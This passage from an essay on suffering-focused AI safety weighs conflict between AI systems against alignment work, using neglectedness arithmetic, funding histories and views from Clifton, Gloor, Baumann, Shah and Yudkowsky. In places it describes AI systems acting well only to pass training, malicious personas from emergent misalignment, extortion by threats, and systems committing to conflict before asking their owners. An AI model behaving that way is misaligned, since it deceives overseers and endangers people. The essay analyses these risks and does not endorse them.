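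It is harder to see why aligned systems would start a war that their owners did not want, because a system that cares about its owner's wishes has good reason to ask before doing something irreversible. Clifton and colleagues concluded that the system would have to be bad at some part of cooperation, or misunderstand what its owner wants from a negotiation, and that asking the owner would also have to fail to prevent the war. They suggested that asking might fail if, for example, the owner had already chosen a design that cannot make or verify the necessary commitments. The system might also have gradually and unintentionally changed what its owner wants, until the owner approves of things that would once have seemed appalling. Or a disaster might have left nobody to ask.

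These conditions make unendorsed conflict between aligned systems much less likely than Clifton's list of causes alone suggests. Such conflict would be most likely when systems commit themselves before asking their owners, because asking afterwards can't prevent it. In the mining case, a call to each owner an hour before the deadline would have come too late, because both systems had already bound themselves. A system that expects a rival to commit first may conclude that it has no time to ask.

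Misaligned systems are harder to influence. Once a system understands that it is in training, it may behave well only to pass, so developers can learn little about its goals from its behaviour. Clifton and colleagues thought that developers might still have some influence before then. Suppose developers train several security systems together and keep whichever gets the highest score. Each system then benefits when the others do badly, so this training may produce spite. The developers can avoid competitive rewards even if they don't know exactly what goals the systems are acquiring.

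The three authors tentatively recommended research on bargaining for aligned systems and on how motives such as spite arise, but conceded that alignment research might be the better way to reduce conflict. They expected most of the disagreement to be about how likely and how destructive various conflicts would be, and did not try to estimate either.

### Leaving the problem to better assistants

If alignment succeeds, AI assistants may be able to do years of research on bargaining very quickly, which is an argument for leaving the problem to them. Clifton agreed that people with aligned superhuman assistants would be better placed to improve cooperation than he was, but he gave five reasons for starting early, some better than others.

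Alignment might fail before the assistants arrive. Nobody could then hand the problem to them, and people might still want to make sure that the misaligned systems did not enjoy causing suffering or use threats. This is a good reason to study how cruel motives arise, but a much weaker reason to study bargaining methods, since, as Clifton pointed out, a misaligned system may not be motivated to use them. He also acknowledged that preventing catastrophic conflict after alignment has failed might be harder than reducing the chance of failure.

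Clifton's most convincing reason is that when AI assistants help to design their successors, they will have to decide how those successors bargain, and a bad choice may be impossible to undo. Someone needs to understand bargaining well enough by then to avoid such a choice. But this requires only a list of dangerous commitments and a good reason not to make them yet, and most of the theory can wait.

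Clifton also worried that competition might push developers to build very powerful systems without first building less capable assistants. This worry has weakened since 2021, as developers have produced a long succession of systems, each better than the last at helping with research. Competition could still stop developers from using these systems for research on bargaining.

Even with aligned assistants, a crisis might move too fast for anyone to work out how to cooperate during it. Methods worked out in advance would help if the people and systems involved knew about them and had already adopted them, which takes more than publishing papers. AI systems would also think quickly, but in a commitment race that may just mean they commit sooner.

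Clifton's last reason was that research on the limits of cooperation might improve strategy more generally. If rival AI systems were likely to waste much of the world's resources through failed bargains, a joint project of the kind Torges discussed would look more attractive, and governments would have to arrange it early. The research serves this purpose only if someone is prepared to act on it.

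In 2022 Clifton and his co-authors concluded that researchers should give less priority to questions that aligned assistants could answer later, and should think more about how to use those assistants safely. In effect, they conceded that a large part of the 2020 agenda could wait. The work that remains urgent is mainly preventing irreversible mistakes and cruel motives.

### Near misses and the effect of alignment work

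Alignment research could still be the best way to reduce suffering if its methods work for any goal, as the reader who brought up Google's search algorithms suggested. In the comments on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann agreed that people could in principle align an AI with the goal of preventing s-risks, which would make alignment and worst-case safety almost the same thing. In practice, though, people would align AI with human values or some economic goal. Baumann noted a possible reply, that the remaining problem is then no longer technical.

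Gloor replied to the same reader that alignment work might make things worse. He said that if most future suffering came from misaligned AI, people who want to reduce s-risks should work on whatever matters most in alignment. But he suspected that the worst outcomes would never arise if nobody tried to align AI. An AI with goals unrelated to human values may kill people, whereas one that is almost aligned might keep them alive forever in conditions they hate, because its designers specified survival and forgot everything else.

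Suppose, for illustration, that expected suffering is 1 unit if alignment succeeds, 10 if it fails completely, and 100 in a near miss. Alignment work that turns a complete failure into a success prevents 9 units of suffering, while work that turns a complete failure into a near miss adds 90. It would take ten such successes to offset one extra near miss. But work that turns a near miss into a success prevents 99 units, and careful alignment work may do this much more often than hurried work.

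Baumann doubted that complete failure was so much better than a near miss. A completely misaligned AI might create vast numbers of suffering minds as a by-product of its plans, and it might fight aligned systems. Goldstein gives a further reason to take conflict seriously, arguing in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AI systems and humans, partly because it is hard to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works. If a complete failure involved 50 units of suffering instead of 10, alignment work would need only about one success for each extra near miss to break even. Baumann added that some developers would try to align their systems anyway, so more effort might make near misses either more or less likely.

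By 2023 Gloor had come close to this position. He thought that progress in alignment could shift failures towards near misses. But he also thought companies would try to align their systems even if every altruistically motivated researcher stopped, so it was hard to tell whether more alignment work would increase or decrease s-risks. The effect might also depend on the method, since using an AI for a single restricted task carries different risks from teaching it human values in full.

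Gloor went on to argue that the question does not matter much. Because it is so uncertain whether alignment work increases or reduces s-risks, he expected its net effect on them to be smaller than that of the best measures aimed directly at s-risks. He concluded that the wider community could pursue alignment and add enough of those measures to reduce s-risks overall. But an effect can be very large even if nobody knows its direction. The average of the good and bad possibilities is still small if they roughly cancel out, and people have to go by this average when choosing what to work on. Suffering-focused researchers who could not tell whether more alignment work would help therefore had a good reason to look for work with a clearer benefit, whether or not it concerned conflict.

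## Neglectedness: was alignment already crowded?

Even if alignment work clearly reduced suffering, one more person might do more good elsewhere, because the people already in a field tend to take the easiest and most useful problems first. The argument for conflict work therefore includes the premise that alignment had far more people working on it, and would continue to.

### What neglectedness measures

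Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives, now and in the expected future, relative to its size. In calculations, effective altruists usually assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same additional share of a problem, so going from 10 researchers to 20 achieves about as much as going from 100 to 200.

Let N be the number of people working on a problem. Let I be its importance, the value of solving all of it, and let T be its tractability, which determines how much of it each doubling of effort solves. The good that these people do then grows in proportion to I × T × ln N, and one more person adds the slope of that curve:

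I × T ÷ N

A newcomer's contribution equals the problem's importance times its tractability, divided by the current effort on it. If two problems are equally important and tractable, but one has ten times as many people working on it, each newcomer to the more crowded one achieves a tenth as much.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people work on alignment and 15 on conflict. A newcomer's contribution to either field is the field's importance times its tractability, divided by the number of people working on it. Conflict is therefore the better choice unless alignment's importance times its tractability is at least 20 times the same product for conflict. The two would tie if alignment were five times as important and four times as tractable.

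The advantage shrinks quickly if the two kinds of work overlap. Suppose a tenth of alignment work also helps against conflict, perhaps because a method for finding hidden goals inside a neural network can find spite as well as deceit. Conflict then already receives the equivalent of 15 + 30 = 45 people, and the threshold falls from 20 to 300 ÷ 45, or about 7. If a tenth of a new alignment researcher's work also counts toward conflict, the threshold falls to 6.

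Overlap also limits how much the growth of alignment can strengthen the case for conflict work. If a tenth of alignment work also helps with conflict, the threshold stays below 10 however many people join alignment, because every ten new alignment researchers also do one person's worth of conflict work. Even with 6,000 alignment researchers, it would be 6,000 ÷ 615, or about 9.8. If the overlap is that large, its exact size matters more than the number of alignment researchers.

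### What the groups claimed

Neither Baumann nor Clifton claimed that alignment was crowded, in the sense of already having about as many people as it could use. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann wrote that relatively few people worked on AI safety as a whole, most of them on alignment. Baumann used stronger language only for worst-case AI safety, which was "about as neglected as it gets".

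In the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) 2021 overview, Clifton saw very little work, relative to alignment, on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems that were each aligned to their owners. He also saw very little technical work outside CLR on the kinds of misalignment that would lead to vast suffering. He expected these kinds of misalignment to remain neglected, given what AI safety researchers cared about, but noted that cooperation failures were starting to attract attention.

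The argument requires only that conflict between AI systems be more neglected than alignment. Someone can believe that alignment has a tenth of the people it should have and still choose to work on conflict because it has a hundredth of the people it should have.

Baumann also warned against counting only the people working on a problem today. If many people will take one up before it becomes urgent, an early researcher may only be doing work that others would have done anyway. Baumann expected many people to start working on alignment as the problem became clearer. If AI developed gradually, with many companies involved, market incentives would also encourage this work, because a powerful system that does not reliably do what its owner wants has little commercial value. Baumann saw no similar incentive for precautions against s-risks and doubted that they would ever become mainstream.

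The economic reasoning is sound, within limits. A company whose assistant ignores instructions loses customers, so it has its own reason to fix the assistant. But if two AI systems fought a catastrophic war, most of the harm would fall on people who had bought neither, so a company that spent heavily on reducing this risk would pay the whole cost and receive only a small part of the benefit. The reasoning is weaker for dangers that appear early and in public, such as a chatbot that turns malicious.

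### How much alignment grew

When FRI published its first proposals on AI safety in 2016, alignment was a tiny field. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. These organisations spent about $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They spent about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and a very loose forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million. At the end of 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had seven research fellows and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. These were probably the two largest technical safety teams in the world.

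Alignment was not crowded, but it was far bigger than anything the suffering-focused groups had. In 2014, the field spent about sixty times as much as FRI.

By 2022 the field was many times larger. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and another 100 in areas such as policy. A repeat of the count in 2025 found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical, and implied that the technical side had been growing by about 21 per cent a year. AI safety training programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete fellowships in 2026, though many will not stay in research.

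These headcounts are rough. Readers of the 2022 estimate thought it too high for several institutes, some of which had only a few people working on safety. Readers of the 2025 version thought the total too low because it left out several Chinese groups and many academics who do safety research outside safety organisations. But no plausible correction would reduce the field to its 2016 size.

Funding has grown even faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grant-makers that relies partly on guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The four largest givers together gave about $525 million, possibly with some double counting. That total is about eighty times what the whole field spent in 2016, and it excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked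 on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff expect about $1 billion of AI grants from its main donors in 2026 and think the field is now short of people who can choose good projects.

Baumann was therefore right that alignment would attract far more people, but it is less clear that markets were the main reason. Only about 90 of the roughly 620 technical researchers in the 2025 count were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Charities, universities and governments pay for most of the rest. But the count leaves out most of the people who train commercial models to follow instructions, which is alignment work in the plain sense of making a system do what its developers intend. If they belong in the total, markets probably explain much of the growth.

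Markets have also helped in a way that Baumann did not describe, by making donors richer. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of such money depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's most important donors, had much of their wealth in AI, and asked how likely the leading companies were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One respondent reported an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. If the companies' value fell that far, alignment might lose a good deal of its funding, and Baumann's forecast would look less secure.

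### How much conflict work grew

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to spend $994,000 in 2020 and to employ the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reported about fourteen staff and a budget of 236,000 Swiss francs a month, or roughly $3.1 million a year. The 300 technical researchers in the 2022 estimate outnumbered CLR's staff by about 21 to 1, close to the hypothetical ratio of 20 to 1.

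But only some of CLR's staff studied conflict. Of its three research leads, only Clifton ran a team on the causes of conflict. Emery Cooper worked on whether agents can have reason to cooperate with others they will never interact with, and Kokotajlo spent much of his time forecasting AI progress. So CLR had fewer than fourteen conflict researchers.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) then cut its budget significantly for 2023 because of a funding shortfall, and it lost two research or executive leaders in 2025. It had five full-time equivalents according to the outside count made that year. CLR was trying to raise $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire up to four researchers and someone to run its community work. Coefficient Giving spent about that much on AI safety every nine hours in 2025.

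While CLR shrank, the wider field of cooperative AI was forming. Clifton's overview pointed to two research agendas from 2020 by people with other motives, one on cooperative AI and one called AI Research Considerations for Existential Safety. That year researchers also held the first workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In May 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss non-profit, committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. In September it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The Cooperative AI Foundation added $500,000 for the same laboratory, its first major grant, according to its *Announcements*.

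CLR was involved in most of this. It had recommended both of CERR's grants, and three of its staff formed the team that set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, a 2021 CLR summer fellow, joined that team and later led the foundation's 2025 report on risks from multiple AI systems. If conflict is less neglected than it was in 2019, this is partly because people who had called it neglected persuaded a donor to fund work on it.

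The sums are still modest compared with those for alignment. CERR's two commitments total $18 million, an amount Coefficient Giving gave away about every sixteen days in 2025. The 2025 headcount lists only two groups under multi-agent alignment, with eleven people in total. It omits the Cooperative AI Foundation and the researchers the foundation funds at other institutions, so the true number is higher.

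Counting those eleven people and CLR's five, and assuming alignment work doesn't help with conflict, alignment would have to be about 39 times as important and tractable as conflict work to be the better choice. If a tenth of alignment work also helps with conflict, the figure falls to about 8. It was about 7 with the invented numbers, so doubling the size of the alignment field hardly changed it.

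### Cooperation in general and the worst cases

Much cooperative AI work is not aimed at catastrophic conflict, though this section has so far counted it as if it were. The Cooperative AI Foundation set out to fund research, scholarships, and shared tests and measures of how well AI systems cooperate. The Carnegie Mellon laboratory was to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, with an emphasis on cooperation. Such work might help two delivery robots pass each other in a corridor but do nothing about an AI system that threatens mass suffering to get its way.

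General progress in cooperation could even make threats more effective. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, has a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor (well under $100,000) from the Cooperative AI Foundation to measure how good AI systems are at coercion. Her project is based on the fact that some abilities help with both cooperation and coercion. A system that can make its promises believable can strike deals that a less trusted system could not, but it can also make its threats believable. By 2021, CLR had begun related work on how to make progress on cooperation without advancing every ability that comes with it.

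The formula's result therefore depends on whom N includes. If N includes everyone in cooperative AI, conflict is much less neglected than it was. If it includes only people working on threats, spite and the worst outcomes, N remains very small, and 80,000 Hours' estimate of fewer than 50 people working explicitly on reducing suffering risks is an upper limit for the explicitly suffering-focused part. But if N counts only specialists on threats, importance and tractability also have to be estimated for that narrower problem, not for the whole danger of war between AI systems.

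Baumann's forecast that precautions against s-risks would not become mainstream has held up fairly well for threats. In 2025 CLR was still drafting proposals for AI companies about safe Pareto improvements in bargaining, which it planned to turn into specific requests in 2026. If companies had a strong commercial reason to adopt such methods, a small charity would probably not have been drafting the policy.

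The forecast was less accurate for cruel motives. CLR's researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour starts to act maliciously in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others then did follow-up research. CLR was interested because it considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks, while AI companies also had a commercial interest because few customers want a malicious assistant. CLR welcomed the attention and plans to work more closely with the wider field, but the more companies work on personas, the weaker the argument that CLR should do it because nobody else will.

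### The funder that also backed Anthropic

CERR grew out of the same circle as CLR. Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in 2019. Vollmer had helped to found FRI, Althaus had written about s-risks with Gloor, and Donnelly chaired CLR's board in 2021. That year, partly on CLR's recommendation, CERR invested in Anthropic, an AI company that Dario and Daniela Amodei had just started to make AI safe. It took part in the company's first two large funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million, according to the EA Forum.

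The people who thought conflict between AI systems was far more neglected than alignment advised their main donor to invest in Anthropic, whose safety research was mostly about alignment. This was consistent with their view, because if Anthropic did well, CERR could spend the gains on conflict work for years.

Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a trillion-dollar public company. CERR had assets of around $200 million when it renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, and it is now called Macroscopic Ventures. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. In a recent job advertisement, it said it spends up to $100 million a year on grants and investments and expects to spend significantly more. The stake in Anthropic probably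 explains a large part of this spending.

Conflict work gets only some of Macroscopic's money. The organization still lists cooperative AI among its priorities, alongside AI governance, the welfare of AI systems, malevolent and fanatical people, and animals. In 2026 it is running a call for proposals with the Astralis Foundation, worth around $10 million, on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) includes helping the great powers coordinate, which might prevent a war between them, but the call is about governments, not how AI systems bargain.

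Having a rich and sympathetic donor didn't protect CLR from a funding shortfall either. In December 2021 CLR warned that it might struggle to continue at the same level without CERR's support. The shortfall came little more than a year later, although CERR's assets in 2022 would have covered CLR's budget for decades. Whatever the reason, the donor's growing fortune did not lead to a larger group of conflict researchers at CLR.

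The investment may also have done harm. If Anthropic has sped up the development of AI, researchers have less time to work out how powerful systems should bargain. Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, was another early investor in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that he has publicly worried that Anthropic and AI in general are moving too fast for society to control. Nolan reported that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it.

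CERR's share of the blame is probably small, because any of the several other investors in the first round might have put in more without CERR. For the same reason, CERR deserves little credit for whatever Anthropic has done for alignment. The strongest reason for the investment was always the money it could earn for neglected work, and so far the investment has only partly served that purpose for work on conflict.

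### Is alignment still far too small?

Many alignment researchers would answer that a field of 600 people is far too small for a problem that might decide whether humanity survives. The amount of money going into building AI supports their argument. Anthropic alone raised about eighty times as much in one share offering as Coefficient Giving expected to give to all AI work in 2026. On this view, nobody should be sent to a different problem on the grounds that alignment is "well staffed".

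If alignment is far too small, the formula already reflects that, because alignment's importance times its tractability will be very large compared with the number of people working on it. That product must still be large enough to pass the threshold. Suppose someone thinks alignment is ten times as important as conflict and equally tractable. On the 2025 figures, conflict is the better choice if the two fields don't overlap, because the threshold is 39. If a tenth of alignment work also helps against conflict, the threshold falls to 8 and alignment is the better choice. So two people can agree about how badly the world needs alignment research but disagree about where the next researcher should go, because they disagree about the overlap.

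For suffering-focused researchers, the answer depends more on whether alignment work reduces suffering at all, which is in doubt because of the danger of near misses. If it does no good on balance, alignment is the worse choice however few people work on it. If it reliably prevents vast suffering, it might be important enough to them to pass any of these thresholds. Neglectedness matters most to someone who thinks alignment work helps somewhat but can't tell whether it helps ten times as much as conflict work or only twice as much.

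### Small fields can be too small

Logarithmic returns cannot be right for very small fields. As N approaches zero, I × T ÷ N grows without limit, so the first person to study any problem would be extremely productive. But a lone researcher has nobody to check the work, no shared vocabulary and often no idea which questions matter.

Increasing returns are more plausible for very small fields. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field's progress grows with the square of its size until it has about 30 people. Going from 5 people to 6 adds 36 − 25 = 11 units of progress, while going from 15 to 16 adds 256 − 225 = 31. The newcomer adds almost three times as much in the larger group, although by the usual formula they would add only a third as much.

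CLR's own reports show signs of this problem. In 2019 it had no lead researcher with academic experience, and it had $600,000 that its grant fund could not hand out, partly because it had failed to fill a post. In 2021 it had no systematic way of getting outsiders to evaluate its research, which it attributed partly to its unusual priorities. Clifton thought that AI safety lacked people who knew enough about interactions between several systems, because the subject draws on many disciplines and most of the field concentrated on one system at a time.

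Increasing returns weaken the case for an individual to enter a neglected field, since that person may learn and achieve more in an established alignment team than as the sixth person in a new field. They strengthen the case for a donor who can pay for twenty people at once. CERR's 2021 commitments make more sense given increasing returns than on a simple reading of the formula, because a foundation, a university laboratory and a yearly workshop give researchers colleagues and critics. CLR's staff departures in 2024 and 2025 may have hurt it more than the number of people lost would suggest. It had to set aside much of its community building during the transition, even though its summer fellowship received more applications than ever.

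### Is conflict neglected because it is hard?

A problem can also be neglected because capable people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. If that is true of conflict between AI systems, the problem's low tractability cancels out the advantage of having few people working on it. This objection is stronger the more people have looked.

Around 2021, few researchers had explored direct approaches to catastrophic conflict. Clifton saw this as a reason to try, since even a few attempts would show whether there was more to find. That argument gets weaker with every year of research that doesn't produce much. At the end of 2021, CLR admitted that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or might do harm if anyone acted on them too soon.

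The neglect also has a less discouraging explanation. Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the money from the four largest funders in 2025, so a subject its staff do not favour will stay small whatever its merits. Rejection by many independent researchers would be good evidence that a subject was hopeless, but a few grant-makers choosing other things is much weaker evidence, particularly if most of them cared mainly about extinction. It is still some evidence, since Open Philanthropy, which remains on CLR's list of donors, had looked at the work and thought it worth supporting only on a small scale.

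Outside AI safety, conflict has never been neglected. Economists and political scientists have studied bargaining, deterrence and the causes of war for decades. If the part of their work that applies to AI systems is equivalent to just 15 full-time researchers, N doubles and the first invented threshold falls from 20 to 10. But few people have asked how to build the lessons of this research into AI systems before the systems start to bargain on their own. Clifton and Baumann had found this gap, which was much narrower than conflict as a whole.

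## Would extinction-focused researchers overlook the worst outcomes?

People who worry mainly about extinction fund much of AI safety research, so the future of conflict work depends partly on how much they care about outcomes worse than extinction. In 2016 Gloor described other researchers as trying to achieve the best possible future. He hoped they would succeed, but thought some people should work on the worst risks in the meantime. He also thought people with very different values could support this work, since nearly everyone wants to prevent vast suffering. These two views are in some tension, because if nearly everyone wants to prevent vast suffering, extinction-focused researchers need some further reason to leave that work to a few small groups.

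### Two projects

Consider a simple model with three possible outcomes: a good future, human extinction, and a hellish future, meaning one full of severe suffering on a vast scale. Project A moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future. Project B moves one percentage point from the hellish future to extinction. Each project is worth 0.01 times the difference in value between the two outcomes it affects.

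Ana scores the good future at 100, extinction at 0 and the hellish future at −10. For her, project A is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 and project B is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so she prefers A. Ben scores the same outcomes at 1, 0 and −100, so for him A is worth 0.01 and B is worth 1. Carla scores them at 100, 0 and −100, so for her each project is worth 1.

Ana and Carla care equally about preventing extinction, and all three would rather humanity went extinct than suffered a hellish future. Ana neglects project B only because she gives the hellish future so little weight, which means that caring about extinction does not by itself lead people to overlook the worst outcomes.

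Researchers can also neglect the worst outcomes because they are less likely. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Suppose extinction has a 10 per cent chance and a hellish future 0.5 per cent, and that a year of work on either risk cuts it by a tenth. That work would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, but the chance of a hellish future by only 0.05 points. Carla now values the extinction work 20 times as much, and she would have to score the hellish future at −2,000 to value both kinds of work equally.

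Even Ana shouldn't ignore project B. If each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount, she should want ten people on work like A for every person on work like B, because at that ratio the next person does equal good on either kind of work. By the 2025 headcounts, there were about 39 alignment researchers for each conflict researcher. If alignment is roughly project A and conflict work roughly project B, Ana could defend that ratio only by arguing that conflict is about four times harder to influence than extinction, perhaps because it is less likely.

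But a lot of conflict work, unlike project B, would help people survive. If two AI systems that serve different groups of people reach a deal instead of fighting, the people are still there afterwards. Moving one percentage point of probability from the hellish future straight to the good one is worth 0.01 × 110 = 1.1 to Ana, slightly more than project A. An extinction-focused researcher therefore has good reason to prevent wars between aligned systems, if such wars are likely enough. Extinction-focused researchers are most likely to overlook work that would make a lost future less terrible, such as stopping a misaligned AI from using threats.

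### Why so few people worked on s-risks

Rohin Shah's assessment of CLR's research agenda fits this arithmetic. He had considered the worst outcomes and decided that other dangers came first, so he recommended the agenda only to people who think s-risks matter overwhelmingly more than extinction. A reader pointed out that some of the agenda would matter under almost any moral view, such as studying when people supervising an AI come to believe its commitments. Shah replied that he still wouldn't recommend working on those parts, although he could imagine the agenda being important for strategy research.

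Dawn Drescher put the question to a wider audience in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, posted on two forums popular with effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Drescher guessed that the chance of an s-risk by shortly after superintelligence arrives was between 0.1 and 10 per cent. She would accept a second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million, though she said the ratio varied greatly between imagined cases. Anyone who shares even a small part of that aversion will choose to prevent hellish futures at almost any probability in that range.

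Most people who replied to *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* did not argue about exchange rates. One respondent thought the most common reason for ignoring s-risks was that they seem very unlikely. This respondent argued that astronomically good and astronomically bad futures are both a tiny share of all possible futures, but powerful agents are trying to bring about the good ones and nobody is trying to bring about the bad ones. Another saw no realistic way for an AI to become motivated to cause suffering, but still ranked s-risks second among all problems. A third pointed out that nobody can blackmail a paperclip-making AI by threatening to simulate torture, because it cares only about paperclips.

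The third point is correct. But when a threat's target does care about suffering, the threatener has a reason to prepare a terrible future, so the claim that nobody aims for one is wrong.

Drescher also listed reasons unrelated to probability. The subject is sad, and wealthy donors may prefer exciting projects. People associate it with negative utilitarianism, and it offers few obvious careers. Extinction would kill people alive today, while the worst s-risks would probably happen to others. One reader reported avoiding the subject because of past trauma related to pain. A forum thread cannot show how common these reasons are, especially since Drescher wrote several of the answers herself and disagreed with some of them. If they are common, better arguments about probability will not make s-risks much more popular.

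### What safety plans leave out

Shah later became the lead author of Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that matches highly skilled people on a wide range of mental tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the dangers into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the AI did not foresee. Structural risks arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing only one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

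Most wars between obedient AI systems would be structural risks. Shah and colleagues put most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", the problem of aligning many AI systems with many different people, in this category. They left structural risks out of their plan and concentrated on misuse and misalignment. They said that each structural risk often needs its own solution, which often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily create. They expected some of their technical work to help anyway. For instance, if developers can train a model to meet any target, governments can regulate models by standards that nobody could write down precisely.

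The suffering-focused groups had predicted that a leading developer would do this, but for a different reason. Shah and colleagues claimed that one company could do less about a war between AI systems than about a rogue AI, not that such a war would matter less. Torges had similarly argued that no developer could solve the problem alone.

Two other choices in the plan work against research on the worst outcomes. Shah and colleagues gave priority to risks where they could foresee how the dangerous abilities might develop, and left more speculative ones, including new risks from superintelligence, for later. This is a sensible rule for a company that may have to act by 2030, but many of the scenarios that worry CLR involve AI systems far beyond human ability. They also grouped risks by the safeguards needed, largely according to who, if anyone, has bad intentions. An AI that acts against its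 developer's wishes counts as misaligned whether it kills people or torments them. The classification does cover some extortion, as misuse when a criminal uses an AI for it and as misalignment when an AI does it against its developer's wishes.

Outside the companies, some writers on catastrophic risk still treat extinction as the worst outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) names extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of meaningful human agency as the strongest concerns. People who had permanently lost control might live in hellish conditions or comfortably under the rule of machines, and the three categories don't distinguish these cases. The analysis does list interactions between AI systems as a possible cause of catastrophe.

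In July, two suffering-focused writers with the usernames jonleighton and david-veldran presented *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026). They argue that people who govern AI have largely overlooked the possibility of intense suffering on a large scale, mainly because society gives too little priority to preventing suffering rather than for technical reasons. They warn that even an AI that faithfully adopted present values could preserve and enlarge society's cruelties, and they urge governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering.

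*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists 21 scenarios, ranging from intrusive monitoring of workers to the spread of wild animals. Three involve suffering inflicted as a tactic, through deterrence, retaliation or conflict. Most of the others are things that somebody wants or doesn't mind, such as the expansion of factory farming. Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* makes the same complaint and proposes that researchers check whether mainstream policies would also reduce suffering, and suggest changes where they would not.

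These writers want more attention for their cause, so their complaint is weaker evidence than DeepMind's own account of what it left out. Their list also suggests that conflict is one of the s-risks extinction-focused researchers are least likely to overlook. A developer who loves meat might want factory farms on other planets, but would not want a war with a rival's AI. Even people who have never thought about s-risks have much more reason to prevent such a war than to object to the farms.

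### Yudkowsky and fates worse than death

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the alignment field and is best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, also thought about worse outcomes. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he defined a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposed that designers make every AI so different from such a system that no simple error could turn it into one.

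Suppose developers write down human values exactly and build an AI to pursue them. If an error reverses the sign of the goal, as in OpenAI's 2019 accident, the AI will pursue whatever people hate most. An extortionist could also use the same description to find the most effective threat. So the more completely an AI represents what people care about, the closer it is to producing the worst possible outcome.

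Yudkowsky considered a remedy much like the platinum sphere that Baumann described at about the same time. Designers could make the AI regard something meaningless as the worst possible outcome, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of the AI's goal then flipped, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. Extortionists would threaten to make the paper instead of threatening to hurt anyone.

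Yudkowsky thought the AI would undo this remedy. Nobody would make the paper unless the AI objected to it, so the AI could prevent it by building a successor that didn't object. Suppose the AI scores the worst outcome for people at −100 and the paper at −110. If extortionists carry out the same number of threats either way, the AI loses less by going back to caring only about people. If it scores the paper at −90, it has no reason to change, but extortionists will threaten people instead. He suggested choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway, and giving it just enough weight for the AI to take easy precautions against it.

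Yudkowsky's preferred solution was never to give an early AI a complete description of human values. An AI that performs limited tasks and avoids any side effects its operators haven't approved does not need to know what people consider worse than death. If its goal were reversed, the result would be no worse than paperclips. He concluded that people who label examples for an early AI could give death and fates worse than death the same label.

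Yudkowsky agreed with the sceptics on Drescher's thread that hellish futures are a small target. The sceptics took this as a reason not to worry, while he expected that protecting against them would take little effort. He argued that an AI powerful enough to save the world will always be close in design to one that could destroy it, but that designers can stay much further away from hellish futures. Because such futures would be so bad, he thought it worth reducing even a tiny chance of them.

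Yudkowsky's proposal is the best evidence that people worried about extinction could see the worst outcomes and take extortion seriously without giving suffering moral priority. But it is not a plan for preventing conflict. Even if an AI doesn't know what its operators fear most, an extortionist can still threaten the operators themselves. The advice has also become hard to follow, since developers now train their leading models on huge amounts of human writing, which describes people's fears in great detail.

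### The workshop, the guidelines and the grant

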